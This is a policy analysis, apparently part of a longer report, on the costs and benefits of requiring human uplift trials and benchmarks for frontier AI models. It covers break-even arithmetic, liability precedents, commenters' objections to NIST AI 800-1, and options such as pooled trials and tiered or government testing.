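Not all of this is due to testing. A developer that is unsure about a model may apply the same filters as a precaution, as OpenAI did with Astra's biology safeguards. A trial that found little uplift could give the developer a reason to relax them.

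### Who bears the burden

For a leading laboratory, a $1.9 million trial is a minor expense, about 0.6% of a $300 million training programme. Delay and the diversion of skilled staff from other work matter more. Established companies also benefit from the Code's concession for models similar to ones they have already assessed, which a newcomer cannot use for its first model.

The same trial would add 19% to the cost of a model that a small developer trained for $10 million. Most small developers will never have to pay for one, because the Code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The law firm ZwillGen notes that some of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must still publish a transparency report with each new model.

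The difficult case is a small company with a very capable model, and such companies may become more common. *Sovereign by necessity?* observes that any fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheap. Laboratory trials are unlikely to get cheaper as fast, because they need people and equipment. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that cheap or subsidised testing might become essential if many new companies reach the frontier, particularly if their models are open. Righetti's suggestion that companies pool their contributions, or that government institutes run the trials, would also help these companies.

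A publisher of downloadable models can't use Righetti's plan to release first and run the trial later, because it can't tighten the safeguards after release. If it needs a trial, it has to delay the release until the trial is finished. The EU's rules do little to reduce the burden for the most capable models, since the Code's transparency chapter exempts open-source models only if they do not pose a systemic risk, as the think tank interface points out. Publishing does let outside researchers study the model at their own expense, using a version that never changes, but their findings come too late to affect the release.

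A company that only builds on someone else's model doesn't pay for trials directly, but Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day review could delay its access to new capabilities. The company is also subject to the developer's safeguards. If a model refuses questions from a small drug company's chemists, the drug company can apply for less restricted access where the developer offers it, or move to a supplier with weaker filters.

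## Whether a testing requirement is worth its cost

Nobody knows how likely an AI-assisted catastrophe is, or how much testing would lower the chance, so nobody can directly compare the benefits of a testing requirement with its costs. Regulators in this position often use *break-even analysis*, which calculates how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. With plausible inputs, a human trial is easily worth its cost if it runs alongside a release, but may not be if it delays the release.

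### Break-even analysis

In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) recommends break-even analysis for rules whose benefits regulators cannot quantify. From 2009 to 2012, he ran the White House office that reviews US regulations. One of his examples is a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. On most reasonable assumptions, the benefits that the Department of Transportation could price fell at least $200 million short of the costs. The department went ahead because of benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child. In a break-even analysis, regulators would ask whether those benefits were worth at least $200 million.

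The main unknown with a rare disaster is usually its probability. Dividing the yearly cost of a requirement by the loss from the disaster gives the smallest drop in yearly probability that would justify the cost. If testing costs $10 million a year and the disaster would cost $1 trillion (both illustrative figures), testing must lower the yearly probability by at least 1 in 100,000. A requirement that lowered it from 100 in 100,000 to 98 in 100,000 would be worth the money.

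A loss of $1 trillion is a reasonable assumption for a severe pandemic. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about outbreaks that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Sunstein gives $9 million as the standard US value of a *statistical life*, which comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, 100,000 deaths count as a loss of $900 billion, which is close to the $1 trillion threshold.

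Most cyberattacks do far less damage. To justify the same $10 million by preventing a $10 billion attack, testing would have to cut the yearly probability by 1 in 1,000, a hundred times as much. That may still be achievable, because serious cyberattacks are much more common than pandemics.

US agencies already use this reasoning for security rules. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024) proposed cyber security requirements for pipelines, railways and other transport that would cost about $307.8 million a year. It could not say how many attacks the rule would stop, so it calculated how often the rule would have to prevent an attack of a given size to cover its costs. For a $10 billion attack (again an illustrative figure), that would be about once every 32 years.

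Another version starts from an estimate of the total risk. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, examined a plan to require more identity documents at US land borders. Using an insurance model, they estimated the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, so the plan would have to reduce that risk by 7% to 13% to pay for itself. If the true risk were half as large, the required reduction would double. They stress that such an analysis cannot show whether a rule will achieve the required reduction.

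### A test has to change a decision

Testing a model prevents an attack only if the result leads the developer to do something different, such as adding a filter or delaying a release, and that change stops an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. The drop in the yearly probability of a successful attack is therefore the probability without testing, multiplied by the chance that the test changes the developer's decision, multiplied by the chance that the changed decision prevents the attack.

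This example assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an attack that uses the model's help and causes $1 trillion in damage. It also assumes that the test has a 10% chance of changing the decision, and that the change would have a 20% chance of preventing the attack. The test then lowers the yearly risk by 2 in 100,000. That reduction is worth $20 million a year, so a $10 million test is worth its cost. If the test has only a 2% chance of changing the decision, it lowers the risk by 0.4 in 100,000, which is worth $4 million a year, and the test is not worth its cost. The test breaks even if it has a 5% chance of changing the decision.

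All three inputs are invented, and the first may be too high. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median probability of 0.2% for a human-caused outbreak of this size in 2028, but that includes outbreaks in which AI plays no part. If one developer's model accounted for a yearly risk of only 0.01%, the $10 million test would not be worth its cost even with a 10% chance of changing the decision.

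With the other inputs unchanged, the required chance of changing a decision depends on what the developer has to do:

| Yearly requirement | Cost | Smallest drop in yearly probability that pays | Required chance of changing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $100,000 benchmark | $0.1 million | 0.01 in 100,000 | 0.05% |
| One trial at the price of Righetti's | $1.9 million | 0.19 in 100,000 | About 1% |
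| Two such trials | $3.8 million | 0.38 in 100,000 | About 2% |
| The example above | $10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 5% |
| One trial and an eight-week delay | $81.9 million | 8.2 in 100,000 | About 41% |

The last row uses the earlier invented figure of $10 million in lost revenue a week. Lost revenue is an imperfect measure of the cost to society, because some customers would buy from a competitor, while others would lose something worth more to them than its price. Even so, the delay accounts for nearly all of the cost. Requiring regular trials is therefore much easier to justify than making every release wait for one.

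Acting on a test result also costs money. If the extra safeguards cost $100 million and the test has a 10% chance of triggering them, they add $10 million to the test's expected cost. In the favourable case, the test would then only break even.

The chance that a test changes a decision depends partly on the standard. It is close to zero if a developer can file the result and release the model anyway, and higher if the developer has agreed beforehand to add safeguards above a certain score. It is also low if the developer has already applied its strictest safeguards as a precaution, although a low score could still let the developer relax them. A calculation that counts only prevented attacks leaves out this benefit.

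### Where the arithmetic can mislead

In *Breaking Bad*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) warns that agencies may compare the cost with the most likely harm and neglect a small chance of an enormous one. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of costing $100 billion and a 10% chance of costing $10 trillion. An official who used the most likely loss would reject the $10 million test, because it would have to cut the yearly probability of an attack by 10 in 100,000 to justify its cost. But the average loss is $1.09 trillion, which makes the test worth its cost.

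Farber doubts that officials can judge even the upper and lower limits of such risks. They failed to foresee that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown or that a deep-water oil rig could suffer a massive blowout. He thinks the case for using break-even analysis widely remains unproven, and that the method's simplicity may give people too much confidence in a subjective judgement.

Officials can also spend too much on preventing harm. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* finds that the United States did so after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it increased domestic security spending by more than $1 trillion over a decade. Officials had focused on the worst cases and neglected how unlikely they were, sometimes adding probabilities they should have multiplied. Justifying a test by describing a pandemic, without estimating whether the test result would change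 anything, is a similar mistake.

Attackers also adapt. LaTourrette and Willis point out that protecting one target may lead terrorists to attack another, which moves the risk without reducing it. Similarly, if one model refuses an attacker, they can try a competitor's model or an open-weight one. The 20% in the example therefore has to account for these alternatives, and it would be much lower for a model that adds little to what anyone can already download.

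### Why developers may test too little

Most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would not be the developer's customers or shareholders. If a $1 trillion disaster would cost the developer at most $50 billion, the favourable test is worth $20 million a year to society but only $1 million to the developer, which would save money by skipping it. Making the developer liable for the damage only partly corrects this, because no company can pay out more than it has.

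The nuclear industry has the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes how US law caps the industry's liability for a radiation accident at the maximum insurance it can get. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the damage. Kierans and colleagues also note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by others if the operators' own security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should similarly remain responsible when others misuse their models.

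Competition adds to the pressure, because a developer that waits eight weeks for a trial may lose customers to one that does not, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. A requirement that covers both removes most of that disadvantage. A voluntary standard can do this only if enough competitors adopt it, or if customers and insurers insist on it.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a think tank, is more optimistic about voluntary adoption. In its comments on the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, it argues that good risk management attracts investors and skilled staff, reduces the risk of litigation and helps companies win government contracts. It cites a finding by the consultancy Bain that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI doubled the profit impact of their AI work. This is weak support for uplift testing, because the comments do not discuss uplift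 tests and well-run companies may be better at both responsible AI and profiting from AI. If testing were clearly profitable, more developers would presumably have published good trials by now.

A shared requirement would also make developers' results easier to compare. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks. These evaluations differ in their tasks and scoring. Four do not give the number of participants, and the data are available for only one.

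### The tugboat and the radio

A developer that skips a test could face a lawsuit even if its competitors skip it too. In 1932 a US court considered the case of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver, at a time when tugs commonly went without one. According to Kierans and colleagues, the court weighed the cost of a receiver against the value of the lost cargo and held that the tug's owner had breached the duty of care, despite the industry's custom.

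The reasoning is close to a break-even analysis, and Sunstein notes that judgments of negligence may depend on this kind of comparison. A $1.9 million trial costs little compared with a $1 trillion loss, but its use is less obvious than that of a radio, which lets a crew hear a storm warning and head for harbour. A developer could argue in court that an uplift trial would probably have given an uncertain result and changed nothing. That defence is much weaker if the developer skipped a cheap benchmark that most competitors run, or chose not to switch on a safeguard it already had.

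Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force in the United States, because a court can use them to judge what was reasonable. If so, even an optional testing clause matters. That legal force may also discourage openness. The trade association SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, warned in its comments on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 that developers may hesitate to release models if publishing their risks exposes them to lawsuits. A company might even avoid running a test if a court could later see the result.

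The tugboat case suggests that not testing is also risky. A standard could reduce the temptation to avoid testing by letting developers report sensitive results confidentially to a government body, although those results might still be used in court.

SIIA also observed that legislators had begun to write NIST's guidance into law, as Colorado did, so a recommendation could become compulsory before anyone knew how to follow it. This is a good reason to word recommendations carefully and to say which methods are unproven, but not to leave testing out of a voluntary standard, because legislators can require tests whether or not the standard mentions them.

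### Objections, and how good the replies are

Industry, researchers and civil society commented on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 in 2024. Few commenters rejected testing, and they disagreed mostly about how much weight developers should put on the results and which developers should have to produce them.

#### Weak tests and false comfort

SIIA described efforts to understand and reduce misuse risk as still "in their infancy". It wanted the U.S. AI Safety Institute to provide technical guidance for each recommended practice, and to label practices without such guidance "aspirational". Supporters of testing raised a similar concern. In *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), GovAI researchers giving their own views, wrote that it was unclear what benchmark scores implied about misuse. They recommended gathering more evidence, including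 through human uplift studies and monitoring after release.

SIIA's request makes sense for a clause that requires a particular kind of trial, but less sense for one that requires developers to report what they tested and how, because reporting needs no settled method. Later evidence confirms that the tests have serious limits, but a test can be worth $100,000 without being very accurate.

A misleading test can do harm, however. If the worked example included a 10% chance that a falsely reassuring result would lead the developer to drop safeguards that would have stopped one attack in five, that risk would cancel the whole benefit of the test.

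The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society raised this danger in joint comments, warning that badly run red-teaming can become "security theater" and that numbers can give a false sense of precision. A model's success at a safe stand-in task may be weak evidence of how it would perform on the dangerous one. People inside a company also have strong incentives to interpret an ambiguous result as reassuring. The two groups recommended consulting outside experts and using qualitative evidence alongside scores.

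Vaccaro and colleagues would require a developer that claims its model gives no worrying uplift to show that the effect lies within limits set before the trial. A finding of "no significant difference" would not be enough. This requirement addresses the problem of small trials well, though it makes trials more expensive. It does not help if the task in the trial does not represent a real attack well.

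#### Small firms and open models

The draft advised developers not to widen access to a model until they had adequately managed the misuse risk. SIIA objected that this would be extremely difficult for any developer to follow, and perhaps impossible for developers of open models. It feared that people would take the advice to mean reducing the risk to zero. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) also asked for separate treatment of open and closed models, and for a mechanism for reporting misuse after release.

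Schuett and colleagues agreed that open models need different treatment but wanted it stricter in some ways. They suggested that developers assess risks more extensively before publishing a highly capable model, and that they not openly release a model more capable than all existing ones, since they could not recall it. The second draft's changes on open models and marginal risk met part of SIIA's objection.

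Schuett and colleagues proposed lighter versions of the practices for less capable models. They suggested using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide to capability, with fuller duties above 10^26 operations. This would spare most small developers, but a fixed threshold goes out of date as developers find ways to train capable models with less computing power. A threshold based on what a model can do would track the risk more closely, but capability is harder to measure.

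#### Developers that do not sign

Developers can ignore a voluntary standard. Those that do save the cost of testing and may win customers from those that comply. They still benefit if the signatories' work helps the whole industry avoid a disaster. An attacker can also choose a model whose developer did no testing. Some leading Chinese developers never made even the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework.

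This objection is strong where customers see little difference between models, but weaker where a signatory's model is well ahead of the rest, because an attacker cannot get the same help elsewhere, at least for some months. Outsiders can also check non-signatories' models. A government institute can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's consent, and buyers can ask the developer of a closed model for its test results, though neither step forces the developer to act on a bad result.

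#### Spending on resilience instead

Money spent on testing cannot also be spent on vaccines, disease surveillance or fixing software. CDT and Data & Society note that the damage from misuse depends on how vulnerable society is. Better disease surveillance would help whichever model an attacker used, as well as in a natural outbreak or an attack planned without AI.

This may be the best objection, because it holds even if the tests are good. If $10 million spent on surveillance cut the yearly risk by 5 in 100,000, it would be a better use of money than the favourable test, which cuts it by 2 in 100,000. But the money for testing and surveillance usually comes from different sources. A developer that skips a trial does not send the savings to a public health agency, so a government that wants both testing and resilience would need to fund resilience itself or charge developers for it.

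Testing can also help direct spending on defence. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a government which learned of a model's strong hacking ability before release could put more resources into cyber security. Companies that run power grids or hospitals would have time to fix flaws. The worked example leaves out this benefit, which doesn't depend on the developer changing its release decision.

CDT and Data & Society also wanted developers to consider a model's benefits, since society may gain from a release even if some risks remain. They recognised that a developer could exaggerate those benefits, so they asked each developer to explain in writing how it weighed them. This is sensible, because a developer that justifies a release by pointing to future medical discoveries should at least have to say how large a benefit it expects from them.

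### Comparing the options

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | No added cost or delay | Developers have too little reason to test for harm to others |
| Reporting only | Cheap, and shows who tests badly or not at all | Nobody has to run a test or act on it |
| Cheap tests for all, costly tests for a few | Puts the money where a result is most likely to matter | The cheap tests may miss a dangerous model |
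| Pooled human trials | Spreads the cost and gives comparable results | Results may arrive after release |
| Tests of safeguards alone | Directly checks what protects the public | Little use for open-weight models |
| Mandatory government testing | Covers every developer, with the same tests | Needs a law, skilled staff and limits on official power |

Without a requirement, some developers would still test their models because they worry about lawsuits, their reputation or the harm itself. The case for leaving testing voluntary is strongest for models that can do no more than those people can already download. For a leading model, voluntary testing depends on a company paying for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

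A reporting requirement would correct some of this cheaply. Developers would have to say whether they had run a human trial and, if so, how many people took part. Outsiders could then judge the evidence, and insurers could charge more where it was weak. But disclosure works slowly, so it might influence the next release more than the current one, and it would help little if every developer reported equally weak tests.

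*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for tiered testing. It is an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. Every general-purpose model would go through a relatively cheap set of capability tests, with some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models below a threshold set by a group of experts would generally be exempt from further testing. Models above it, and any intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would face more rigorous benchmarks on particular dangers, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Vanschoren also recommends shared testing facilities and open-source benchmarks to reduce the burden on individual developers.

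The second tier consists of benchmarks, so the proposal does not require human trials, although Vanschoren considers red-teaming indispensable. A standard could add a third tier, of human trials, for the few models that do well on benchmarks of dangerous capabilities. This fits the break-even figures, because a cheap screen is worth its cost even if it has only a tiny chance of changing a decision, and the expensive trials would be limited to models for which a 5% or 10% chance is believable. The leading models already beat experts on many biology tests, so nearly all of them would reach the top tier.

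A general screen could miss a model that is mediocre overall but trained on specialised biological data. Vanschoren makes an exception for models designed for highly sensitive fields, and Schuett and colleagues suggest extending the NIST guidelines to biological design tools. Both depend on someone identifying such models before they cause harm.

Pooled trials would make the top tier affordable. Vaccaro and colleagues, like SecureBio, would forecast uplift from benchmark scores. They would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast passes a set level. Government AI institutes would keep secure registries of results and combine data from different developers. To be worth their cost, two trials a year at the price of Righetti's would need only about a 2% chance of changing a decision, and a result that applied to several developers' models could change more than one. A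 company that refused to contribute would still learn from the published findings, so the organisers would need a membership fee, a government grant or a levy.

Open-weight models would still need their trial before release. To limit delays, a standard could set a benchmark score above which the developer keeps the model closed until the trial is finished.

Some developers could test only their safeguards. This is often cheaper than measuring uplift, and a failed safeguard usually gives the developer a clear problem to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted NIST to add a practice of regularly checking which misuse developers catch, which they miss and why their protections fail. But a safeguard test does not show how strong the protection needs to be. A filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests might be excessive for a weak model and inadequate for a strong one. CDT and Data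 & Society add that a customer who trains a model further can accidentally weaken its safeguards, even with harmless data. A developer that offers such training would have to test for this too.

Only mandatory government testing, which Microsoft now supports for the most advanced models, fully deals with developers that refuse to sign, at least within the country that passes the law. Officials can use classified information about real attackers, and they do not profit from a low score. But they can also be wrong, slow or politically motivated, and the unpublished US framework shows how hard it is for outsiders to check them. A law would need to make the criteria public, set a deadline for the result and let developers appeal.
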